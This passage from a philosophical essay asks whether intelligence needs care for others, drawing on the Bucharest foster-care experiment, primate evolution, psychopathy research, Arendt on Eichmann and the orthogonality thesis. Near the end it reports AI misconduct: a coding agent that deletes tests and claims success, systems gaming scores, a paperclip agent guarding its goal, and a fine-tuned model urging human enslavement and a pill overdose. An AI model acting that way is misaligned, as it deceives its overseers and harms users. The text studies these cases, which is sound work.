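The performance view can count helping someone else become capable as an ability. Legg and Hutter could treat the nursery as one more environment and reward the father for his daughter's progress. The reward would be hard to set, because success partly depends on aims she doesn't have yet. None of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test covers this ability, so Gopnik has a good case that such tests leave out something people do with great skill. But a supporter of the performance view could add a test for it without changing his mind about what intelligence is.

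Caregiving is more closely connected to ethics than the thermostat is. The torturer can use everything he knows about his victims without wanting anything for them, but a caregiver in Gopnik's sense must aim to make another person independent. She needn't feel much affection, and a tutor may do it for the money. But a tutor who drops this aim and just gives his pupil the answers is no longer doing the job.

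The swindler follows the widow's moods more closely than her own son does, but he has already decided the outcome, and her independence is an obstacle to it. So he isn't exercising this ability with her, though he may still have it. A cartel boss can raise his daughter patiently, encourage her to argue with him and accept that she may not want the family business, while selling drugs to other people's children.

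## Do minds need other people to become intelligent?

According to the origin claim, a child could not become intelligent at all without relations with other people. A cartel boss who patiently raises his daughter is using his own ability, and he may also be making her more intelligent. Psychologists can test part of the claim by comparing children who received different kinds of care, and biologists can study whether living in groups made some species more intelligent than others.

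### The Bucharest experiment

In 2001 Romania had tens of thousands of abandoned children, many of them in state institutions. Staff in such places typically look after many children each, have them eat, sleep and use the toilet on a fixed schedule, and seldom respond to any one child. Researchers had long suspected that this harmed children's minds. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, studies generally found that the older children were at adoption, the lower their IQs. But none of those studies assigned children at random, so families may have chosen the healthiest and brightest first.

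The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which American researchers set up at the invitation of Romania's secretary of state for child protection, avoided this problem. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and left out 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew numbers from a hat to decide which half of the remaining 136, aged 6 to 31 months, would go to foster families and which half would stay in the institutions. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and paid 56 foster families themselves. They also tested 72 children from the same maternity hospitals who had always lived with their parents.

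The design meant leaving 68 children in institutions, and people have argued about its ethics ever since. The researchers pointed out that these children received the same care they would have without the study, and that the authorities could still move them to families. By the age of 54 months, only 20 of the 68 were still in institutions. The researchers still compared the children by their original assignment, which keeps the comparison fair but probably understates the benefit of foster care.

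Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah and colleagues published the early scores in *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007). In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022), Humphreys, King and colleagues reported on 95 of the children at age 18 and 40 others who had never lived in an institution.

| Average score | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
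|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

The average score in the general population is about 100. Each column comes from a different test, so the table doesn't show that anybody became less intelligent with age. The children assigned to foster care scored about eight or nine points higher than those assigned to stay, at 18 as well as at 4. This is unusual, because gains from early childhood programmes often fade. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines the results from every age and puts the advantage in IQ at about 0.4 standard deviations, with no clear sign that it shrank.

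Timing seemed to matter at first. At 54 months, children who had joined a foster family before 18 months of age averaged 84.8, and those who joined after 30 months averaged 71.5. These groups had only 14 and 8 children, and the differences by age of placement could easily have been due to chance, although they were clearer at 42 months. Nelson and colleagues considered whether the first two years were a special period for mental growth, but preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier was better. By adolescence, the advantage of early placement had faded, and children who still lived with their original foster family were doing better than those who had moved. However, families may also have found it harder to keep children with more problems.

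Foster care closed only 7.7 points of the 36-point gap at 54 months. In *Memory and Executive Functioning in 12-Year-Old Children*, Bick, Zeanah and colleagues (2017) still found significant problems with visual memory in the children who had lived in institutions. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* also describes their recovery as incomplete, and suggests that gaps may widen with age because advanced skills build on simpler ones. But the institutions may not have caused the whole gap. The abandoned children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth than the others, and the researchers couldn't account for their mothers' care and nutrition during pregnancy.

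Because a random draw decided which children moved to a family, there is good evidence that the move raised their IQs, but this doesn't show that intelligence is impossible without relations with others. The children who stayed could still answer many of the testers' questions, and they too had grown up among staff and other children. Testing the strict version of the origin claim would require children whom nobody had looked after, and they would have died as babies.

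### Was it care or stimulation?

A foster mother comforts a child who has fallen over, but she also tells him the names of everything on the kitchen table. If the naming rather than the comfort made him more intelligent, a bored tutor who didn't care about him might have helped him just as much.

To find out what had raised the scores, Humphreys and colleagues calculated how much of the nine-point advantage at 18 they could account for with two measures from early childhood. Researchers had watched the children with their carers and rated the quality of the care. They had also assessed how securely attached each child was, meaning roughly how far the child could rely on the carer for comfort and safety. Quality of care accounted for 4.4 points (49 per cent) and secure attachment for 6.4 points (71 per cent). Good care tends to make children more secure, so the two overlap and the percentages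 add up to more than 100. Height, weight, head size, motor development and hormonal reactions to stress didn't explain a significant part of the advantage.

This is some evidence that affection matters, and it fits the programme's aim, which was to improve relationships, not IQ. But nobody assigned attachment at random, and a bright, talkative toddler may be easier to become close to. A high rating for care may also partly reflect how much the carer talked to the child. The project's social workers were trained to encourage attachment and to stimulate children's language, so the foster parents probably got advice on both. Humphreys and colleagues say they can't rule out better food, schools or neighbourhoods either.

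Other evidence favours stimulation. At 18, the foster children's largest advantage was 11 points, in verbal comprehension, as we would expect if conversation had helped them. In an American experiment, the Carolina Abecedarian Project, children from disadvantaged families received high-quality early education while staying with their own parents. At 21, they still had higher IQs than a comparison group.

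Care and stimulation may also work together, with affection making stimulation more useful. A toddler who trusts her foster mother may cross the room to see what is in a drawer because she knows she can run back if something frightens her, while a frightened child may never open it. If so, an experiment that separated care from stimulation completely would be hard to design and probably cruel to carry out.

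Even if affection alone made the children more intelligent, it would be a cause of their intelligence and needn't be part of it. A young woman who stops speaking to her foster parents at 18 doesn't lose nine IQ points. The experiment also concerns what other people did for the children. It suggests that children need someone to take responsibility for them, but it gives no reason to think they must take responsibility for anyone else.

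### Humphrey on clever primates

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, described two months he had spent watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains. The gorillas had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Yet great apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories. Natural selection doesn't usually preserve abilities that take a lot of resources to maintain if animals never use them, so Humphrey wanted to know what the apes needed their intelligence for.

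Humphrey doubted that intelligence evolved for making tools. Chimpanzees fish for termites by poking sticks into the mound, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying an older chimpanzee, and don't have to work it out. Humphrey suggested that a good technique can be a substitute for intelligence. He thought apes need to be clever to deal with one another, because a rival may change its plans in response to what they do. He compared social life to chess, in which a player has to think several moves ahead about what the other will do. If apes who are better at this have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last, and intelligence keeps increasing until its disadvantages become too great.

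Chess players only want to win, but Humphrey thought social animals also feel sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to make a partner's goals partly one's own. Apes and humans have long childhoods, and others must feed and tolerate the young while they learn. An ape therefore has to look after its own interests without breaking up the group it depends on. Humphrey concluded that the main role of creative intelligence is to hold society together.

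If he is right, this supports the origin claim for apes and humans as species. But the social life he describes rewards cheating as well as kindness. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten described a young baboon, Paul, who watched an adult female, Mel, dig up a root and then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother ran up and chased Mel away, and Paul ate the root. Byrne and Nadia Corp later compared 18 kinds of primate and found more reports of deception in those with a larger neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in learning and reasoning. Selection for social skill could therefore have favored deception as easily as trust.

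Humphrey also gave a reason to doubt that human minds evolved to gain knowledge. He thought people naturally treat things as if they were other people, and make mistakes as a result. For example, a gambler who has lost on red all evening keeps betting on red, as though the wheel would eventually give in. Humphrey remarked that thinkers from Bacon to Popper had told people how they ought to think without describing how they do. This objection applies to the accumulation view only as a claim about evolution. Someone can still believe that people ought to use their minds to pursue knowledge, even if those minds evolved for social life.

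### Fruit or company?

Humphrey admitted that some animals didn't seem to fit his theory. Wolves have complex societies but may not be clever enough, while orang-utans are very clever but spend much of their time alone. He also pointed out that biologists had no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar used group size as a measure of social complexity, and the size of the neocortex compared with the rest of the brain as a measure of intelligence. Primates that lived in larger groups tended to have a larger neocortex. The idea that social life explains primates' large brains became known as the social brain hypothesis.

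As an undergraduate, Alex DeCasien believed that the demands of social life drove the evolution of large primate brains, she recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. She later noticed that one study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another had found them in species that live and mate in groups of several males and females. Each finding was presented as support for the hypothesis. In 2017 she, Scott Williams and James Higham published an analysis of more than 140 species. After accounting for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that neither group size nor mating system explained differences in brain size. Diet did, and fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

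There are two ways to explain the effect of fruit on brain size. Finding and eating fruit may take more intelligence than eating leaves, because fruit is scattered, ripens at different times, and sometimes has a tough skin. Or fruit may supply the energy that a large brain uses. If the second is correct, a fruit diet explains how primates could sustain large brains but not what they used them for, which might still be social life.

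Later research partly supports both sides. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used different statistical methods and concluded that diet and social life each had an effect. *Diet drove brain and dental morphological coevolution in strepsirrhine primates*, a paper on lemurs and their relatives, describes diet as a main predictor of brain size across primates, but adds that social life is important among monkeys and apes.

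In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 earlier analyses and found that social life and cooperation are correlated with total brain size and neocortex size, while diet is correlated with brain size relative to the body. A gorilla, for example, has a large brain but an enormous body, so it ranks much higher on total brain size than on relative brain size. Biologists would have to know which measure is the better guide to intelligence before they could say whether social life or diet matters more. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Shultz and Dunbar found that neocortex size predicts group size, but this could be because a larger neocortex lets primates keep track of more companions, whatever made it larger in the first place.

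Octopuses are a difficult case for the view that all intelligence has a social origin. Most species live largely alone, and a female usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young don't learn from her. Yet octopuses can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes. Someone who holds the view could limit it to human intelligence, which depends far more on learning from others.

### Apes and two-year-olds

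In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under one of several cups or choosing the right tool to reach it. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning to open a tube by watching a person do it.

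| Correct answers | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orang-utans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though they should have been ahead on both kinds if humans were simply more intelligent than other apes in every way. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special ability to learn from others, which appears early and later allows them to learn far more about the physical world. The study didn't follow the children as they grew up, so it can't show this later effect directly. Christophe Boesch, who studies wild chimpanzees, objected that the comparison was unfair because only the children were tested by a member of their own species, and because captive apes may not show what wild ones can do.

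One task apes find difficult is using a pointing finger to find hidden food. Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello, who both worked on the 2007 study, had earlier found that chimpanzees do better if a person reaches for the right container as though he wants the food for himself. Tomasello thinks apes understand rivals well enough but don't expect anyone to help them. A child assumes that an adult who points is trying to help. If Tomasello is right, children learn quickly partly because the people around them usually help them and tell them the truth.

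### The three-stage puzzle box

Helping may matter even more for cumulative culture, in which people improve on what others have worked out until they have something none of them could have invented alone. Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues studied its beginnings in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave chimpanzees and children a box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door aside gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and gave a better one, and turning a dial gave the best. The chimpanzees could earn carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could earn increasingly attractive stickers.

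Each of four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours, and only one chimpanzee reached the third stage. No capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. Eight small groups of children aged three and four had only two and a half hours, but in five of the groups at least two children solved the whole box.

The children also told each other what to do or showed each other with gestures, and they gave away some of the stickers they had won. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching or giving of this sort in the chimpanzees or capuchins, which also copied one another less closely. Children who received more help or copied more tended to get further with the box.

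These results don't prove that helping caused the success. Dean and colleagues didn't randomly assign children to receive help, and perhaps sociable children were also better at puzzles. A child also has to win stickers before she can give any away. The children could talk, too, so language may explain why they could teach each other. But teaching is a plausible cause, since a child who hears "push that button" doesn't have to discover the button for herself.

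### Does knowledge depend on kindness?

If the children needed one another's help with the three-stage box, people who want knowledge to grow have good reason to care about helping. Bacon's research college would learn little if its members hid their results or lied to one another. This supports the origin claim for cumulative knowledge, and it is a serious objection to the view that inquiry is the work of solitary minds. Deutsch and Popper could readily agree, since both thought criticism from others essential.

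However, animals can also learn things that are too hard for them to discover alone just by being near others who know how to do them, even if those others have no intention of teaching. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees never learned to open a two-step puzzle box on their own. When the researchers trained a few bees, some others learned to open it by foraging alongside them. The same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues described a puzzle that none of 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary had solved in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to solve it.

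Acquiring human knowledge usually takes more than watching others. Hardly anyone could learn long division by watching a stranger do it, so somebody who knows it has to slow down and explain. But the teacher may be doing it for money. An experienced swindler may also patiently train a younger one because he needs an accomplice. The younger swindler can read any book in the public library without having helped to write or pay for one. A community in which everybody took knowledge without contributing any would probably learn very little, but one person who does this can become highly knowledgeable from other people's work.

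Someone who wants knowledge to grow therefore has a reason to want honest colleagues and willing teachers, but only as long as they are the best way to gain it. Wealthy Romans, for example, often had educated Greek slaves, whom they could sell, teach their sons to read Homer.

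## Can someone be highly intelligent and care about no one?

According to the necessity claim, nothing is intelligent unless it stands in ethical relations to others. One clear case of an intelligent being that stands in no such relations would refute it. A Roman boy could learn Homer from a slave without caring what happened to the slave, but he isn't a clear case because he probably cared about his mother. People usually look for one among psychopaths, Nazi officials, imaginary machines with strange goals, and language models that researchers have trained to behave badly.

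### Psychopathy and IQ

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. The usual assessment in prisons, designed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare, has 20 items that an assessor scores from 0 to 2 each. In North America people usually count as psychopaths if they score at least 30 out of 40, so two psychopaths can have quite different traits, and one of them may still care about a relative. Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure milder psychopathic traits in the general population. They often study these traits together with narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends, and call the three the dark triad.

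*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that people high in psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism were, on average, about as intelligent as other people. According to Clearer Thinking, the correlations between IQ and these three traits were between −0.05 and 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. The results supported neither the "evil genius" idea familiar from films nor the opposite idea, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage.

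The people in those studies were mostly ordinary working adults, few of whom would count as psychopaths. Olga Sánchez de Ribera, Nicholas Kavish and colleagues covered more of the research on offenders in their 2019 meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*. They found that intelligence had a correlation of −0.07 with total psychopathy scores and −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on a history of breaking rules and laws. A later meta-analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, again found correlations close to zero.

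A correlation of −0.07 is very small. Suppose IQ and psychopathy both follow a bell curve. People whose psychopathy scores are two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 per cent of the population, would then have an average IQ of about 98 instead of 100. About 16 in 1,000 of them would have an IQ above 130, compared with 23 in 1,000 people overall. Clearer Thinking found a stronger correlation, −0.24, between IQ and sadism in its sample of 701 people. Even if that were accurate, about 5 in 1,000 people with equally extreme sadism scores would have an IQ above 130.

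If standing in ethical relations means treating others well, these figures count against the necessity claim, which then implies that no highly intelligent person treats everyone badly. They don't prove that such people exist, since someone with a high score may still care about somebody. But if lacking concern for others destroyed intelligence, we would expect people with much less concern than average to be much less intelligent, and they aren't.

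A defender of the claim could object that IQ tests leave out the kind of intelligence that matters here. Psychopathic people also tend to do worse on tests of emotional intelligence, according to Mètode's *Hannibal Lecter*. But some of these tests ask people how well they look after their relationships, and somebody who doesn't care about relationships will score lower. People can also do worse on a test and still have a good deal of the ability it measures.

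### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Most children can tell moral rules from conventional ones by about age four. They say hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking in class would be fine with her permission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put similar cases to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The other patients made the distinction, but the psychopaths didn't. They were also less likely to explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts somebody.

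Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as if they were conventional. Instead, they treated conventional rules as moral, saying that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. He suggested that they wanted to show the staff they had learned to respect rules. If so, the test may have measured how they wanted to appear rather than what they knew.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to avoid this problem in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick these out. A prisoner who condemned everything to make a good impression would get half the answers wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough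 evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

This seems a better test, but it is also easier to pass without understanding. The prisoners had to know which acts other people consider morally wrong, as a tourist might know which foods are forbidden in a religion she doesn't follow. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that they themselves saw hitting someone as wrong.

The difference matters for a weaker reading of the necessity claim, which requires only that an intelligent being be answerable to others. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that psychopaths aren't morally responsible for what they do, partly because Blair's results suggest that they can't understand what makes it wrong. If Levy is right, a psychopath with an IQ of 130 may be intelligent without being answerable, and even the weaker reading is false. If Aharoni's prisoners knew enough to be responsible,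 they were answerable, and their case doesn't refute the weaker reading.

### Is the fault in reasoning or in feeling?

Philosophers have also used psychopaths to test two theories of morality. Hume thought that moral judgement depends on feeling, while Kant thought that acting immorally is irrational. In 2002 Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths are a problem for Kant's view, because they seem to reason about as well as other people but lack the normal emotional response to suffering. If he is right, a person can be intelligent without having moral concern for others.

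Jeanette Kennett replied the same year that autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet many are conscientious and care a great deal about acting fairly. She concluded that empathy isn't what makes someone a moral agent. In her view, psychopaths lack a concern to find out what they have reason to do and then do it. Heidi Maibom added in 2005 that psychopaths often reason badly about their own interests. Hare describes a man who wanted beer for a party but had left his wallet at home, a few streets away. Instead of going back for it, he picked up a piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, badly injuring the attendant.

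That man was thinking badly even by his own standards, which gives the excellence claim some support. But his indifference to the attendant may not have been the cause. In *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, about 60 offenders played a game in which they bet on the throw of a die. In the usual version, a player who bets on one number wins or loses 1,000 and loses about 667 a throw on average. A player who bets on four numbers wins or loses 100 and gains about 33 on average. Offenders with more antisocial traits, such as impulsiveness, chose worse bets (the correlation was −0.35), but callous offenders didn't.

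The evidence that psychopaths lack feeling is also less clear than Nichols's argument requires. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combined eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between total psychopathy scores and emotional responses. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* measured skin responses to emotional pictures and found no significant link with psychopathy. Blair's own theory is narrower. He thinks psychopaths respond too weakly to signs of other people's distress, but they could still respond normally to other things, such as a snake.

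So nobody has shown that a single fault, in reasoning or in feeling, explains everything about psychopaths. A callous person who plans well and controls his impulses seems entirely possible, and he would be less likely than the man with the piece of wood to end up in a prison study.

### Arendt on Eichmann

Before the Nuremberg trials, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the captured Nazi leaders an IQ test. Hermann Göring scored 138, higher than about 99 per cent of people. Göring was devoted to his daughter, so he did care about someone. But if loving one's daughter is enough to satisfy the necessity claim, it has very little to do with ethics.

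The political philosopher Hannah Arendt gave a different account of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She reported on his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* two years later. She had expected a monster but saw a man who spoke in clichés and never seemed to consider how anything looked to another person. Eichmann had complained at great length to the Israeli policeman who questioned him, a Jewish refugee from Germany, that it was unfair he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, and he apparently expected sympathy.

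Arendt insisted that Eichmann wasn't stupid. She said his failing was thoughtlessness, and wrote in *The Life of the Mind* (1978) that highly intelligent people can have it too. She used "thinking" to mean the silent conversation in which a person asks himself what he is doing and has to live with the answer, rather than solving problems or gaining knowledge. She took this idea from Socrates, who said he would rather disagree with everyone else than with himself. Someone who holds such conversations will hesitate to commit murder, because he would then have to live with himself as a murderer.

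Arendt rejects the necessity claim, since she accepts that people can be intelligent without thinking in her sense. Her view supports the excellence claim only if such thinking is part of full intelligence. It might be, since people do it with their minds and Eichmann's lack of it made him misjudge even the policeman in front of him. But Arendt distinguished thinking from intelligence, so she may be describing a separate ability that some intelligent people lack.

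Arendt may also have been wrong about Eichmann. The historian Bettina Stangneth studied the interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he defended the killing at length and regretted that he hadn't finished it. Stangneth thinks the dull official in Jerusalem was partly a performance. If so, Eichmann had thought about what he was doing and approved of it. Arendt's teacher, Heidegger, spent his life thinking and still joined the Nazi party. Both cases would weaken the necessity claim, because a man who thinks hard and serves an evil cause is stronger evidence against it than one who doesn't think.

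### The orthogonality thesis

Human examples are of limited use here because people usually care about somebody. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) considers what sorts of mind are possible. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

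He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals. He argues that a very skilled planner could have almost any goal, because planning well for a goal doesn't require the goal to be good. For example, somebody who is good at organising deliveries could deliver vaccines or heroin.

Bostrom says "almost" because he accepts some exceptions:

- A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal.
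- An agent's goals have to be connected to the way it makes decisions, which may take some intelligence.
- A mind that can change itself and badly wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says that it doesn't imply anything about how easy it would be to give an intelligent machine a particular goal. It also doesn't imply that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely, so it could be true even if nearly every intelligent being in the universe were kind. Studies of psychopaths can't settle it either, because even if every human psychopath were stupid, a clever psychopathic machine might still be possible.

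Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, but calls the man intelligent because he might still be superb at planning.

The thesis depends on the performance view. Somebody who thinks that intelligence includes choosing good goals will reject Bostrom's definition, and he gives her no argument against her own. But she can no longer say that indifference to others would make a being incapable. If a machine could outwit every army on earth and felt nothing for anyone, she would have to explain what it lacked other than goodness. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares Bostrom's thesis with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent,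 and notes that Bostrom's is narrower. Bostrom doesn't need to show that an evil machine would be fully reasonable.

### Could moral knowledge motivate any mind?

A sufficiently intelligent being would be motivated to act well if there are moral facts, if it would discover them, and if nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Olle Häggström set out this objection in 2018, and Leonard Dung examines it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Philosophers call the last of these assumptions internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality leaned towards believing in moral facts and about 41 per cent towards internalism. He adds that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second.

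Dung replies that internalism is a view about when to say that someone is making a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and publish in the best journals, but feel no inclination to do what he says is right. Internalists can accept that he could exist, but they say that he isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong. Dung points out that this isn't comforting, because they would say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone.

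His reply seems decisive about whether the machine is dangerous, but less so about what intelligence is. On the internalist view, the professor can't make a kind of judgement that nearly everyone else makes, and a defender of the excellence claim could call that a gap in his understanding. Dung would answer that the professor lacks only a motive, since he can answer every question about ethics correctly. People disagree in the same way about whether the swindler fails to see something about the widow or simply doesn't care.

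Bostrom thinks that even if fully grasping a moral fact would motivate anyone, a machine could be an excellent planner without the ability to grasp such facts fully. Sekatskaya is more hopeful that humans and machines might come to share moral values, but *Against Coercion* (2026) still distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it. We blame people for doing wrong because they can know better and still do it.

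In a more cautious version of the objection, reported by Dung, Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, so engineers couldn't easily remove the second without damaging the first. Railton doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible. He cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but the correlation between psychopathy and general intelligence is −0.07, which suggests any damage to general intelligence is slight. Dung adds that a machine could learn to recognise what matters morally and still not want to act on it.

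### Is intelligence already full of values?

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it is at once predicting that the berry is poisonous and judging it to be bad. Evolution has given animals many such mechanisms for picking out what is relevant. Without them, an animal would have far too much to think about.

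Heylighen illustrates the difficulty with chess. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow about 4 × 10⁸⁸ (30⁶⁰) possible sequences. Nobody could examine them all, and outside chess there is no limit to what might happen next. He thinks a machine that judged every step only by whether it led to more paperclips would never finish planning. Language models avoid this because they learn from human writing what usually follows what, and absorb human values along with the knowledge. He says a language model asked to design a paperclip factory will never suggest using people as raw material.

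The argument about relevance is persuasive, but Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which needn't be moral. A burglar walking down a street notices open windows, dogs and unlit porches because of what he wants, and ignores the flowers. Rousse made a similar point about care, saying that drug traffickers have it too. Heylighen also says that natural selection promotes selfishness. If Heylighen is right, an intelligent being must find some things more important than others, but it doesn't follow that other people must be among them.

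A machine with one goal also need not examine every possibility. Chess programs have winning as their only goal, but they learn which positions are promising and ignore most of the rest. Dung points out that developers can train AI systems to pursue almost any goal they can score. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles forever because this earned more points than finishing the game. Dung admits that nobody knows whether this kind of training could produce all the abilities a superintelligence would need. If it can't, highly capable machines may be limited to a narrower range of goals than Bostrom supposes.

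### Would an intelligent being revise its goals?

People sometimes ask themselves whether what they want is worth wanting. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that a superintelligence should be able to do this too, and so should be able to notice that making paperclips isn't worth destroying the world. If it couldn't, it would be less intelligent than we are in an important respect.

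Dung replies that a machine could have this ability and no motive to use it. A machine that wants only paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because giving it up would mean fewer paperclips. Sekatskaya describes a similar case in which somebody offers you a reward to take a pill that would stop you caring about babies and perhaps make you enjoy killing them. You would refuse because you care about babies now. A being that cares only about paperclips has the same kind of reason to refuse a pill that would make it kind.

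Bostrom allows that an agent might still have reasons to change its goals. It might make itself value keeping promises so that others will trust it. Or one of its goals might be to become more compassionate. But in each case the reason comes from a goal it already has.

Human beings don't seem to work quite like this. A lawyer who goes to a funeral may come home doubting her career, although she had no goal that required her to reconsider it. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which we don't revise, or that humans and machines may differ. The first suggestion isn't very convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for a political cause.

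Even if Müller and Cannon are right that intelligence includes questioning one's goals, doing so doesn't always make people better. An official who takes bribes to support his family may reflect on his life and conclude that he has been too soft and should leave his family and keep the money. To establish the excellence claim, one would also have to show that people who reflect well end up caring about others.

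In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Chang (2026) treats intelligence as the ability to pursue goals and wisdom as the ability to question them. In one of his examples, a user asks a coding agent to clean up a project. The agent deletes the tests that would have revealed the program's faults and reports success. Chang thinks more intelligence wouldn't have helped, because the agent never asked what it ought to preserve. But a cleverer agent might have realised that the user wanted to keep the tests. Chang also argues that intelligence can't include wisdom because the orthogonality thesis would then be false. Anyone who thinks intelligence does include wisdom already rejects that thesis, so this argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

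### Does understanding one's dependence make one ethical?

In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, a self-published essay, Morari (2026) calls the paperclip machine a logical contradiction. His main argument runs as follows:

1. To control a complicated world, an agent needs an accurate picture of it.
2. An accurate picture includes the agent itself and what it depends on.
3. An agent that sees what it depends on will take care of it, because destroying it would defeat the agent's own goals.
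4. This concern for the systems one belongs to is what ethics is.
5. An agent that knows all this but doesn't act on it isn't fully intelligent, just as a smoker who knows the risks hasn't connected his knowledge with what he does.

The first two steps are reasonable. The third gives an agent reason to look after whatever it needs, but only for as long as it needs it. A farmer depends on his pigs and looks after them well until he sends them to slaughter. Morari argues that no agent can ever become independent of its surroundings, because processes such as the weather are too complicated to predict or replace. Even so, an agent that always depends on the weather could stop depending on people.

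So the fourth step fails, unless ethics is only prudence. Morari says that an agent's competing aims force it to balance one against another, and that this serves the same purpose as ethics. But a general who has to choose between sending fuel and sending food to his troops may be invading a peaceful country. The comparison with the smoker doesn't help either. The smoker wants to live, so his habit conflicts with one of his own goals, but a man who feels nothing for the people he ruins has no such conflict.

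Morari considers a ruthless chief executive who understands people very well and uses them for his own advancement. He answers that such people eventually destroy the organisations they depend on, and cites Enron, WeWork and Theranos. Those companies did collapse or nearly collapse, but that is why we know their stories. To show that ruthlessness limits power, he would also have to count the ruthless executives who retired rich. And if the executive's only problem is that people find him out, he could solve it by hiding his ruthlessness better, without caring about anyone.

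Morari accepts that ruthless people can be partly intelligent, so he is defending the excellence claim, not the necessity claim. His argument supports the more modest conclusion that an agent who needs others' cooperation has good reason not to destroy their trust.

### Training a model on insecure code

Researchers can change a language model's behaviour and then test its abilities. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that they had given GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, extra training on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the answer contained undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or how to treat people.

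Afterwards the researchers asked the model ordinary questions. Sometimes it said AI should enslave humans. When a user said he was bored, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it chose Göring, Goebbels and Himmler. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because they had trained the model to do one bad thing and it had started to do many others. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and about 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.

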